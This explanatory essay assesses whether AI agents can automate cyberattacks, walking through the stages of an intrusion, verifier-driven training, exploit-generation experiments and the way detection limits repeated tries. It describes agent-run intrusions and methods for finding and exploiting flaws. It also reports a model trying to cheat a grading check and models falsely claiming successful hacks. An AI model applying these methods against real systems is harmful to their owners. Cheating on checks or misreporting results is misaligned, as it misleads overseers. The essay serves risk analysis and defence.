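# Whether AI models can automate cyberattacks, and why hacking may be an early AI capability

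## What a cyberattack consists of and what automating one means

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, disrupt or take data from a computer system without the owner's permission. Criminals carry out cyberattacks for money, and states do so for intelligence or sabotage. These attacks have long depended on people with the uncommon skills needed to read unfamiliar software, find its flaws and navigate networks they have never seen. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write and run code. Researchers, governments and AI companies want to know how much of an attacker's work these models can automate.

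People who discuss whether AI can automate cyberattacks often use the same words to mean different things. "An attack" may mean solving one break-in puzzle or spending a month inside a bank's network, and "automate" may mean anything from answering a hacker's questions to replacing the hacker. An invented example helps to distinguish these meanings.

### One intrusion, stage by stage

A hypothetical company makes packaging machines and employs 600 people. It has a website for spare parts, a gateway that staff use to log in from home, several hundred office computers, and a few servers that hold machine designs and payroll. A criminal group wants to copy the designs, lock the servers and demand money.

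The group starts by finding a weakness. From outside, it gathers what it can about the company's staff, its internet-facing machines and the software they run. It hopes to find a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The login gateway has one. Its manufacturer announced the flaw and released a fix five weeks ago, but the company's only network administrator is waiting for a quiet weekend to install it. A vulnerability like this is called a known flaw, or n-day. It is public and usually has a fix that many systems still lack.

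If the administrator had been quicker, the group might have looked for a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix because the software's maintainers do not yet know about it. That would have been much more work. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), notes that finding one can take months of expert research. An attacker often needs neither kind of flaw, because a stolen employee password gives the same access.

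To break into the gateway through this flaw, the group needs an exploit, a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain an ability the attacker should not have. The group can build one on its own copy of the gateway software, where the company won't notice failed attempts. For widely used products, someone may already have published one.

To get in, the group runs the exploit against the company's actual gateway, which may differ from the copy in ways the group cannot see. When the exploit works, the group can run commands on one machine, but that machine doesn't hold the designs. The group then has to move between machines, which defenders call lateral movement. It works out what else is on the network, collects account names and passwords, and gains higher permissions where it can. It has to keep track of many details, such as which password worked where and which servers had nothing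 useful. Eventually it finds the design files among years of old invoices, copies them out and encrypts the servers.

Once inside, the group also has to stay unnoticed. The company pays an outside firm to watch for strange logins and large transfers at night, and one alert analyst could end the operation.

The attackers then have to make use of what they have gained. To turn stolen files and locked servers into money, someone has to negotiate with the company and its lawyers, collect the payment and hide where it came from. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* counts money laundering among the "softer" skills in the full life of an attack. A spy agency would instead need engineers who could tell which drawings were worth having.

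Defenders divide attacks in several standard ways. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin's Cyberattack Chain has seven stages, from reconnaissance to "actions on objectives". MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a catalogue called ATT&CK that sorts attackers' behaviour under 15 goals. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks in the October edition. *Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, condenses the catalogue into five phases. All three schemes end once the attacker has done the damage inside the victim's systems. This suits defenders, who have little reason to trace the money afterwards, but it leaves out work that an attacker has to do.

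Some stages also hold an attacker back more than others. Rodriguez and colleagues call a stage a bottleneck when it presents significant hurdles, and they look for bottlenecks because making those stages easier would change the most. If a working exploit for the gateway is already on the internet, a model that can write another saves the group very little time, but a model that could find its way through the internal network might save it a week.

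### Agents and the tests they take

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a network, it needs software, called scaffolding, that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. On the packaging company's network, an agent might list the machines it can reach, try connecting to one and use the reply to decide what to do next.

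On every turn of the loop, the model reads and writes text, which developers measure in tokens, or fragments of words. The token budget is the number of tokens a model may use on one attempt, and it sets most of the cost. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway across the network has failed, but the same agent might have finished with ten times the budget, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

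Researchers cannot lawfully test agents on a company without its consent, so they build substitutes. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a hacking exercise in which the player proves success by retrieving a hidden string. A CTF based on the example might contain only the flawed gateway, with the string in a file that an outsider should be unable to read. It would test whether the player can find the weakness, build the exploit and get in. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a person or an agent can attempt a whole multi-step attack. A range based on the example would include the gateway, the office computers, the servers and perhaps a stand-in for the firm that watches for intruders. Designers sometimes leave out the stand-in, which makes the exercise considerably easier than a real attack.

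### Four levels of automation

The group could hand over very different amounts of this work to a model.

| Level | Who decides the next step | Who carries it out | At the packaging company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person | A person | A group member asks a model to explain the gateway flaw, then does the work alone |
| Single steps | A person | The model, within one task | The model writes and tests the exploit and hands it back |
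| Directed operation | The model, between a person's approvals | Mostly the model | An agent explores the network while a person picks the victim, reads the findings and approves the theft |
| Full automation | The model | The model | Someone states the goal and returns when the servers are locked |

Most recorded misuse is near the top of the table. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so these shares may not hold for attackers in general.

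The standard example of a directed operation is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. An AI agent did 80–90% of the work against about thirty targets, and according to *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, the human operators stepped in at only four to six decision points. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo on the case from the think tank IAPS, says the humans "shifted from operators to supervisors" who chose targets, reviewed findings and approved further action.

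The 80–90% figure measures saved labour, not how close the campaign came to full automation. If the operator's remaining share is a fifth to a tenth of the old effort per target, one person can run five to ten intrusions in the time that one used to take. That is a large gain, but it is still limited because someone has to be awake to approve actions. With full automation, the limit depends on computing costs and the number of suitable victims.

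Supervision can also lower the skill an attacker needs. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which examines when civilians who use such systems become legally responsible for the harm, considers a hacktivist who approves each step an agent proposes. The hacktivist still makes the decisions, but the agent may suggest steps the hacktivist would not have known to take.

*BlueSTAR* cites a July 2026 intrusion as an example of full automation. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and carried out the whole intrusion in thousands of separate actions. The agents were models undergoing an evaluation, and no criminal had chosen the victim. The case is good evidence that an intrusion can run without a human operator, but weaker evidence that a criminal could have agents break into a company of his choice.

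People disagree about where directed operation ends and full automation begins. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapts the six-level scale used for self-driving cars and argues that a system is not fully autonomous if a human can veto it at any point. His main example is XBOW, a program that hunts for vulnerabilities. Its makers advertised it as needing no human input, although their own security team reviewed its reports before submitting them. He concluded that no fully autonomous system existed and that one might never exist. His company develops a competing product, which he places one level below the top. His point about hidden reviewers is a good one, but his top level requires a system to handle every security task, including defence, under all conditions, which is far more than a criminal needs. An agent that robs one company with badly patched software, without human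 help, has automated that attack even if it would do poorly elsewhere.

A system that can run unattended is not necessarily competent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the agent is. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that most of 47 offensive systems operated largely without human approval, but this describes how researchers set the systems up, not how often they succeed.

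### Four questions in place of one

"Can models meaningfully automate cyberattacks?" is really four questions, and the answers need not agree.

Models may be able to do some stages of a cyberattack, such as building exploits, but not others, such as negotiating a ransom. A capture-the-flag (CTF) result is evidence only about the stages the exercise includes.

To automate a whole attack, an agent must chain the stages together. Suppose it has a 90% chance of completing each stage, gets one try at each, and fails independently from one stage to the next. Its chance of completing seven in a row is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. At 99% per stage, the figure is about 93%. Real agents can often retry, but a noisy failure can get them thrown out, so the calculation only illustrates why small gains in reliability can matter so much over a long attack. The *International AI Safety Report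 2026* (2026) found that agents typically failed by running irrelevant commands, forgetting the state of the operation and being unable to recover from simple errors. In February it reported no known end-to-end attack in the real world, but the Hugging Face breach made that out of date within months. Guru and colleagues also found that chaining distinguished the November 2025 campaign from others. Its 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk actors in their data, but few of those actors had an agent joining the techniques into one operation.

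Researchers call a defended network a hardened target if it has up-to-date defences and no deliberately planted weakness, though they differ on how much this requires. The IAPS memo calls the victims of the 2025 campaign "well-defended", but also says that the attackers used AI to exploit existing gaps such as unpatched systems and default passwords. The packaging company could be classed either way, because it paid people to monitor its network but had a five-week-old flaw.

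Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. Hamin and Scott distinguish two effects: models may make skilled attackers more effective, or they may let unskilled people attempt attacks they could not attempt before. The first is mostly a worry about states, and the second about the number of attacks. Models can provide uplift without full automation, since good advice may be enough to get a beginner past the initial barrier. An impressive capability may also change little where a cheap substitute exists. Criminals can already buy ransomware from specialist suppliers, for example.

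There are four main positions in the debate over these questions. Some researchers expect hacking to be among the first skilled jobs that models learn to do well, because a machine can check whether an attempt worked. Others reply that only part of an attack can be checked this way. A more sceptical group argues that tests make models look more capable than they are, or that technical skill is not what limits attacks. A fourth group accepts that models will become good at hacking but expects defenders to benefit more than attackers, since defenders can use the same feedback to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

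## The argument that hacking falls early because success can be checked

Some researchers expect hacking to be an early AI skill because an exploit, like a sudoku, is much easier to check than to solve. An attacker may need weeks to work out how to make a program misbehave in a useful way, but a single run on a test machine shows whether the exploit works. If a computer can do the checking, developers can train a language model on the results of its own attempts, and users can let it keep trying until something works.

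A problem can still be hard to solve when its answers are easy to check, though. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of factoring. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and publishes the product, a computer can confirm the right pair in a split second, but finding that pair is practically impossible. Much of the internet's encryption depends on this difficulty. The argument about hacking therefore needs a second premise, that a model guesses well enough to find a correct answer in a feasible number of tries.

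### Training on results

Language models first learn by predicting text that people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This takes an enormous number of attempts, which would be slow and expensive for people to score, so developers want a verifier, an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in December 2025 that training against such checks had become a major new stage in building language models that year.

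The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general prediction in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable. Exploits have most of them, and so does programming, because programmers already write test suites, which are collections of small automatic checks that a program must pass.

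| Wei's property | Running a test suite on a program | Running an exploit on a copy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Mostly, but the tests may leave out something the users wanted | Yes, since the attacker either gained a forbidden ability or did not |
| A check takes seconds | Usually | Usually |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, with enough copies |
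| The result tracks real quality closely | Partly, since faulty code can pass every test | Closely for that copy, but the real target may differ |
| Solutions can be ranked from better to worse | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Only if someone adds checks for partial progress |

Passing a test is stronger evidence of success for an exploit than for ordinary software. A shopping website can pass all its tests and still charge some customers twice because nobody tested for that. If an exploit opens a forbidden file, it has done what its author wanted, at least on the test machine.

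Karpathy's version of the argument sets three conditions for the environment where a model practises, in a passage that Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, quotes in full. The environment must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that an automatic process can score each attempt. A copy of a program on a developer's own computers easily meets all three, because the developer can restore it after a crash, run a thousand copies side by side and inspect each one afterwards. Wei's contrasting example is a new diet, which is easy to propose but takes years to evaluate.

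Wei supports his law with the record of AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify, and models have solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without an easy check would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the progress came from verifiability. The word "proportional" is also loose, since nobody has measured verifiability in units. The law is better read as a forecast of which skills will improve first.

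David Brumley's *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how his team turns hacking tasks into training material. Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief AI and science officer of the security company Bugcrowd. The team puts a flawed program into a sealed environment that starts in the same state every time. The model gets tools to examine the program and must submit an input that makes it misbehave. A separate grading program then runs the input and records what happens. Brumley doesn't let another language model do the grading, because he finds that models readily claim to have hacked something when they haven't.

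The check also has to measure the intended skill. A crash proves that a program has a fault, but not that anyone could use the fault to take control. If the grader rewards every crash equally, the model can earn its reward by finding the same easy bug over and over. If the grader accepts only the bug that the designer had in mind, it will wrongly fail a model that finds a different one. Brumley says that half of the hand-built challenges in a hacking contest his team won in 2016 contained vulnerabilities their designers didn't know about. He proposes asking the model for all the vulnerabilities it can find, counting the distinct ones, and penalising claims that fail when the grader runs them.

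Reinforcement learning also has difficulty with problems where every attempt fails, because there is no success to make more likely and the model learns almost nothing. Trainers can address this by starting with easy targets and rewarding partial progress. Brumley's group has divided exploiting a browser component into 16 steps, from triggering a known flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. A model that reaches the sixth step gets credit for six, so trainers can rank solutions from better to worse, which a simple pass-or-fail check doesn't allow.

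Brumley reports supplying some partner companies with up to 10,000 of these training environments a month. As a supplier, he has an interest in presenting them as important, and he does not estimate how much they have improved any model. But the number illustrates Wei's point, because it would be very hard to produce 10,000 new exercises a month in a field where an expert had to mark every answer.

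What models have learned probably depends on commercial value as well as on whether success can be checked. In April 2026 Karpathy gave two reasons for the rapid progress in programming and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The first was that a machine can check success in these domains. The second, in the passage Willison quotes, was that they are worth more to business customers, so AI companies assign more staff to them. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* cites a talk in which Karpathy said that users depend on whatever the laboratories decide to include in training. A skill may therefore improve slowly if no company cares about it, even when success can be checked reliably, and security skills could have improved more slowly if software had been a less valuable market.

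The companies' accounts of their training differ. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities, according to Fast Company Middle East. Anthropic did not train its Claude Mythos Preview model on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article attributes the model's hacking skill to training in coding, reasoning and acting independently. If that is right, hacking may improve early even without exercises like those Brumley sells, because training on programming tasks, where success can be checked, also teaches much of the skill needed for hacking. Security training and coding training overlap, however, since a model that practises fixing broken programs also practises finding what is wrong with them.

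### Retrying until something works

Training uses feedback to improve the model. A finished model can also use feedback on the problem it is working on. Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* describes both as searches against a verifier. The developer searches for a model whose answers pass many checks, and the user for one answer that passes one check.

A user with a good verifier can tolerate a model that usually fails. Suppose an agent has a probability p of building a working exploit on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all of n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

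1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 2% chance of success on each independent try, it needs 50 tries on average to succeed once. Its chance of at least one success is 87% after 100 tries and passes 95% after 149.

These figures matter only if the user can pick out the success. Without a verifier, someone using the 2% agent has to go through a hundred candidate exploits to find the two or so that work. Even a slightly faulty verifier is a problem when successes are rare. If it wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, about a third of the exploits it passes from a 2% agent won't work. For an agent that succeeds once in a thousand tries, about ten out of eleven won't. Wei's requirement that a check closely track real quality therefore becomes more demanding as the task gets harder.

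The formula also assumes that the agent could eventually break into every target, but some targets may require an idea that the model never produces. For those targets p is zero, so more attempts don't help. The table compares an agent that has a 2% chance on every target with one that has a 2% chance on 60% of targets and no chance on the other 40%.

| Tries per target | Success if all targets are within reach | Success if 40% are beyond the model |
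|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% |
| 50 | 64% | 38% |
| 100 | 87% | 52% |
| 149 | 95% | 57% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 60% |

The agent in the last column never succeeds on more than 60% of targets, however many tries it gets. An evaluator who put its average single-try success rate of 1.2% into the formula would predict success on 99.8% of targets after 500 tries, which is too high by 40 percentage points. Evaluators therefore can't tell much about what an agent can do with many tries from a low single-try success rate, even if they use the formula. They have to run the extra tries and check whether the agent keeps succeeding on new targets.

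Real attempts are not fully independent either. A model may make the same mistake about a program fifty times, in which case fifty attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. People who run such searches therefore vary the starting point, so that the model goes through the code differently each time.

The calculation so far treats each attempt as a fresh guess, but agents can do better by keeping what works. Suppose an exploit needs four steps and the agent has a 10% chance of getting each one right. If it learns only whether the whole exploit works, it succeeds about once in 10,000 tries. If it can check each step and save the ones that work, it needs about ten tries per step, or forty in total. Similarly, a compiler that points to the faulty line helps a programmer far more than learning only that the program doesn't run.

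In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Anthropic security researchers Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say that the company's Claude model works best when it can use a "task verifier", a trusted tool that confirms whether its output achieves the goal. In a two-week search, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. The researchers say that task verifiers helped Claude find these flaws, but they did not publish a comparison with the same search run without one, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

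### Automated bug-finding before language models

Security researchers used automatic checks to search for flaws long before language models could write code. The most common method is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. A crash works as a check because it is very easy to detect and often means that the program has mishandled its memory, a mistake that an attacker may be able to use to take control of the machine.

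Fuzzing finds many bugs, but random inputs rarely satisfy a long list of preconditions. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws in projects that fuzzers had been testing for years, including some that had gone unnoticed for decades. One was in a small library that handles GIF images. Its developers had assumed that compressing an image always makes it smaller, and the flaw appears only when a rare file breaks that assumption in a particular way. The researchers note that a fuzzer could have executed every line of the library and still missed the flaw, because triggering it takes a specific sequence of operations. Claude worked out from the compression method what kind of file would trigger it, then made one.

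Another older technique, symbolic execution, is less random. It treats a program's input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would send the program down a given path. DARPA, the US military's research agency, organised a contest around tools like these. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page says that over 100 teams entered at the start. In the final, held in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, the machines had to find flaws, exploit them and repair their own software without human help. DARPA (2016) called it the world's first all-machine hacking tournament. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reports that the winner, Mayhem, built by Brumley's team at the company ForAllSecure, used symbolic execution to search deep into programs. It won the $2 million prize even though it crashed more than halfway through the final.

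The organisers of DEF CON, a large hacker convention, then invited Mayhem to play against human teams in their capture-the-flag contest. It finished last, although it was ahead of some teams at times.

Checkable success was not enough for earlier tools to take over this work. Fuzzers and Mayhem had fast, accurate verifiers that used little compute, and they could make far more attempts than any language model can. But they lacked a good source of guesses. A fuzzer has no information about what an image format is for, so it cannot pick out which assumptions made by the format's designers might be false. People who now expect rapid progress claim that language models supply good guesses.

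### A case from vulnerability research

Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, makes the boldest version of that claim. In March, he predicted in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Ptacek, 2026) that agents would drastically change exploit development within months, and that much high-impact vulnerability research might soon consist of pointing an agent at a program's source code and asking for zero-days.

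Ptacek argues that a leading model's training already covers an enormous amount of source code and how the parts of widely used systems connect. It also covers the published bug classes, the recurring types of programming mistake on which most exploits depend. A researcher finds a vulnerability by looking for places where one of these patterns appears, then working out whether an outsider's input can reach it. Ptacek thinks language models are exceptionally good at this kind of search. He adds that a trial shows whether the exploit works, and that an agent can keep trying after failures.

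Ptacek also thinks that a shortage of expert attention has protected ordinary software about as much as any deliberate defence has. Skilled researchers have always been scarce, and they prefer valuable and prestigious targets such as web browsers. None of them has spent a month on the software in most printers or routers. Once expert attention becomes plentiful, attackers no longer have to choose their targets carefully.

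Ptacek's main evidence is a two-pass method that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described to him. In the first pass, a short script runs the model once for every file in a software project. Each time, the model starts from that file, looks for an exploitable vulnerability and writes a report. In the second pass, the model receives each report in a fresh session and checks whether the flaw is really exploitable. Starting from a different file each time gives the variety that repeated tries need, and the second pass removes many of the mistakes. Ptacek writes that the success rate was "almost 100%".

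He doesn't say what that is a percentage of. He probably means that nearly all the reports that survive the second pass describe real flaws. Even so, the method may miss most of the vulnerabilities in a project, since no check can show what remains to be found. The figure also comes from a conversation with an employee of the company that sells the model.

The second pass is weaker than the checks the general argument relies on, because a model is judging a model's report. Brumley rejects using a model as the judge in training. Anthropic's published work used stricter checks. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors because crashes and standard detection tools make them fairly easy to confirm. The company's researchers, and later outside experts, validated the findings before reporting them. By February they had confirmed more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities. That count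 is better evidence than the percentage, but it doesn't show the whole process running without people, because people did the final validation.

The choice of memory errors also shows that some vulnerabilities are easier to check than others. A program that mishandles memory often crashes, but one with a logic error, such as letting one customer read another's invoices, keeps running normally. To notice the error, a verifier has to know what the program was supposed to allow. Ptacek thinks Carlini's method also works on such flaws, and he mentions a serious one that it found in Ghost, a program for running websites. One example is weak evidence, but a tester can often write a suitable check for a given application, for instance by planting a record that no outsider should be able to read.

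The April 2026 blog post *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* describes a longer version of the process, with a more concrete check at most stages. One agent reads the code and lists suspected flaws, much as older code-scanning tools do. A second tests whether any input can reach the suspect code, which resembles symbolic execution. A third varies the input until the program crashes, as a fuzzer would. The last tries to turn the crash into a working exploit and improves it step by step. According to the post, models in 2025 were often limited to the first stage, and as a result bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, received floods of worthless reports. In this account, results improved largely because agents were allowed to run code and see what happened.

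Ptacek asked experienced vulnerability researchers about his forecast. None disagreed with its direction, but some doubted how far it would go. One thought that layered defences would keep exploits difficult even when flaws became easy to find. Another expected agents to produce working zero-days in nearly everything, but only by recombining published techniques. Many expert techniques have never been published, and it is unclear whether models can rediscover them. Some targets may need a trick that no model has read about or can invent, which is a practical example of the ceiling in the retry table. Ptacek answers that most exploit development isn't new science, and that his own most consequential findings were usually boring.

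### Heelan's experiment

The security researcher Sean Heelan tested part of this argument in January 2026. He was interested in what he calls industrialisation, the point at which an organisation's output on a task depends on how many tokens it can buy instead of how many experts it employs. Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, sets two conditions for it:

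- An agent must be able to search the space of possible solutions without human help. It needs an environment to work in, suitable tools, and enough ability to react sensibly to what it finds, so that spending more tokens covers more of the possibilities.
- The agent must have a way to verify its solution that is fast and accurate and doesn't involve a person.

Fuzzers and Mayhem met the second condition but not the first. Heelan considers exploit development the ideal case because the environment is easy to build and the definition of an exploit already specifies what to check.

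His target was QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, the language of most interactive web pages. An agent he had built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had already found a zero-day in it, so no published exploit existed for a model to copy. Heelan gave this flaw to agents based on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked them to build exploits in six scenarios, which differed in which modern protections were switched on and what the exploit had to achieve. In each scenario, an automatic check looked for an effect that QuickJS could not produce in normal operation.

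The agents built more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 solved four. Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5. The agents solved most scenarios in less than an hour. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and 50 million tokens, and cost about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so he puts the true cost closer to $150.

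Heelan published his code and the agents' output, so other people can check the result. *AI and Security*, a commentary on the German technology news site heise online, praised this openness and noted that his checks had caught one of the models trying to cheat. Cheating is a common risk whenever an agent searches for a solution that passes a check, because the more attempts it makes, the more likely it is to find a way to pass without doing the task.

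Heelan cautions that QuickJS, though a real program, has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript components of Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex. Heelan also notes that the agents used known gaps in the protections, as human exploit developers usually do, rather than finding a new, general way to defeat them. The way the agents combined these gaps was new, however, and in the hardest scenario GPT-5.2 found a route that Heelan hadn't seen before and couldn't find described online.

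He concludes that, as the tasks got harder, he could keep getting solutions by using more tokens, and that his budget ran out before he reached the limit of the models' ability. That is true of his tests, but they covered only six variations on one flaw in one program. GPT-5.2 solved everything he gave it, so the experiment cannot show the limit of its ability. He also gave the agents the vulnerability, so the costs include building an exploit but not finding the flaw.

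Anthropic's Firefox project included a test much closer to the larger targets in Heelan's first caveat. Ben Asher and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the vulnerabilities it had found in the browser. They ran the test several hundred times from different starting points and spent about $4,000. Claude succeeded in only two cases, both in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's normal protections, including the sandbox that limits the damage from such flaws. The 149 tries in the earlier example would cost roughly $4,500 at Heelan's price of $30 a run. Both tests had a good verifier and similar budgets, but their results were very different, and the obvious difference between them is the difficulty of the target.

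The Firefox result doesn't show whether the failed cases were impossible for Opus 4.6 or just unlikely, because several hundred tries were spread over many flaws and each flaw got only a few. In either case, a better model can succeed where Opus 4.6 failed. Brumley later reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had gained full control of Chrome's JavaScript component through 30 of 41 known flaws. The tests aren't equivalent, because those flaws were public and Heelan's was not, but the result makes Heelan's first caveat less reassuring than it was in January.

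Heelan is much less confident about the rest of an intrusion, where an agent has to do some of its searching on the victim's network and one mistake can end the attempt.

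## The argument that only part of an attack gives such feedback

Heelan bases his doubt on a third condition for industrialisation. An agent can build an exploit through offline search, which means trying solutions on its own copy of a system, where a failure wastes only computing time. Other parts of an intrusion need live search, which means trying solutions on the target itself. Someone may notice a failure there, and one wrong action can end the operation. He lists four such tasks: getting in with an exploit, moving between machines, keeping access, and using that access to steal data.

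In the packaging company example, the criminals can run ten thousand faulty exploits against their own copy of the login gateway without anyone noticing. But if their third attempt on the company's real gateway crashes it on a Monday morning, the administrator will investigate and may finally install the fix that has been available for five weeks.

Heelan says his experiment is weak evidence about whether agents can search a live network, because using more tokens helped his agents by giving them more attempts, and on a live network each extra attempt is another chance to be noticed. He doesn't say that agents will fail at it.

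### Feedback at each stage

| Stage | Is there an automatic check? | How fast and accurate is it? | Can the attacker practise on a copy? | What does a failure cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a memory error | Yes, the program crashes | Seconds, and rarely wrong | Yes, if the attacker can get the software | Computing time |
| Finding a flaw in program logic | Only if someone has written down what the program must not allow | Fast, but misses any rule nobody wrote down | Yes for published software, rarely for a company's own website | Computing time on a copy, odd requests in the logs of a live site |
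| Building an exploit | Yes | Seconds, and exact for the copy | Yes | Computing time |
| Getting in with the exploit | Yes, the attacker has access or doesn't | Seconds, but a failure seldom reveals its cause | Partly, since the real settings may differ | An alert, a crashed service or a captured exploit |
| Deceiving an employee | Yes, if a password or payment arrives | Hours or days, and silence is ambiguous | Not on that person | A warning to the rest of the staff |
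| Moving between machines | Yes for each login, no for whether the route leads anywhere useful | Seconds per step | Only roughly, since the attacker learns the layout from inside | An alert, then eviction |
| Staying unnoticed | No | No result until defenders act | Against security products, but not against a particular team | The whole operation |
| Finding and taking valuable data | Yes for copying, no for value | Seconds for copying, much longer for judging value | No | A transfer that someone notices |

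Most of the live stages do have a check, often a quick one. For example, an attacker can quickly see whether a stolen password opens the payroll server. But on a live network, the attacker can no longer fail without consequences.

Flaws in program logic don't cause crashes, so an agent may have no way to check whether it has found one, even offline. If a company's spare-parts website accepts the same discount code twice, the agent can't tell from the source code alone whether the sales department intended it. If the company wrote the website itself, the attacker usually has no copy to test offline, so each test is a request to the live site.

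When an attacker tries to deceive people, feedback is slow, and what works on one person may not work on another. An employee who ignores a fake invoice may have recognized it as fake or may be on holiday. The attacker can rehearse on a language model playing the employee, but that only shows what fools the model. Writing to ten thousand people produces usable statistics but alerts some of them, and an attacker who needs to deceive one particular payroll clerk gets very few tries.

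Staying unnoticed is the hardest stage to learn from, because the attacker sees no response whether the defenders have noticed nothing or are watching and preparing one. Even a setback is hard to interpret. *BlueSTAR* assumes that an intruder who sees a password stop working or a machine become unreachable can't tell whether a defender did it or something broke. The assumption is plausible because passwords expire and servers restart on every network.

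### What detection does to repeated tries

The earlier retry calculation treated failures as free. Suppose instead that each try succeeds with chance p, and that defenders catch each failed try with chance d, which ends the operation. After one try, the agent has succeeded with chance p. With chance (1 − p)(1 − d), it has failed unnoticed and is back where it started. If S is its overall chance of success, then

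S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

and solving for S gives

S = p / (p + d − pd)

An agent with a 2% chance of success per try will eventually succeed if nobody catches its failures, and it will need 50 tries on average. If getting caught ends the operation, its overall chance of success drops to 29% when defenders catch one failure in twenty, and to 9% when they catch one in five. The operation then lasts about 14 tries on average in the first case and 5 in the second, ending in either success or detection.

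| Chance of success per try | No failures caught | 5% of failures caught | 20% of failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 29% | 9% |
| 20% | 100% | 83% | 56% |
| 50% | 100% | 95% | 83% |

A larger token budget can't raise these figures, because they are already calculated for an agent that keeps trying until it succeeds or defenders stop it. Using a better model or practicing on a copy can raise them, because both increase p. But an intrusion usually has several live steps, and an agent with an 83% chance at each of five steps gets through all of them only about 40% of the time.

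The formula leaves out how p and d can change during an attack. A real agent learns from its failures, which can raise p, but alerts also accumulate, which can raise d. The formula also assumes that successful actions never trigger alerts, although the successful theft of ten thousand design files can itself set off an alarm.

There is now some evidence that agents can search a live network when mistakes have few consequences. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without planting a route through it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), with their cyber safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the models forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test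 them, and reports medians of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is live search, and it goes well beyond the evidence Heelan could cite in January. Automated protection was running, but no security team was there to remove the agents, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when d is large.

### Ways around the limit

An attacker can do some of the search offline by building a replica of the target. This is easy for a product anyone can buy, such as the packaging company's gateway, and much harder for a whole network whose layout the attacker doesn't know. As a rough guide to the work involved, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. But AISI had to invent a well-defended network, while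 an attacker needs to reproduce only the few machines between it and its target, and agents can do some of the building. Replicas will probably become easier to build, but they can't include anything the attacker hasn't yet seen, and they lack the people who monitor the real network.

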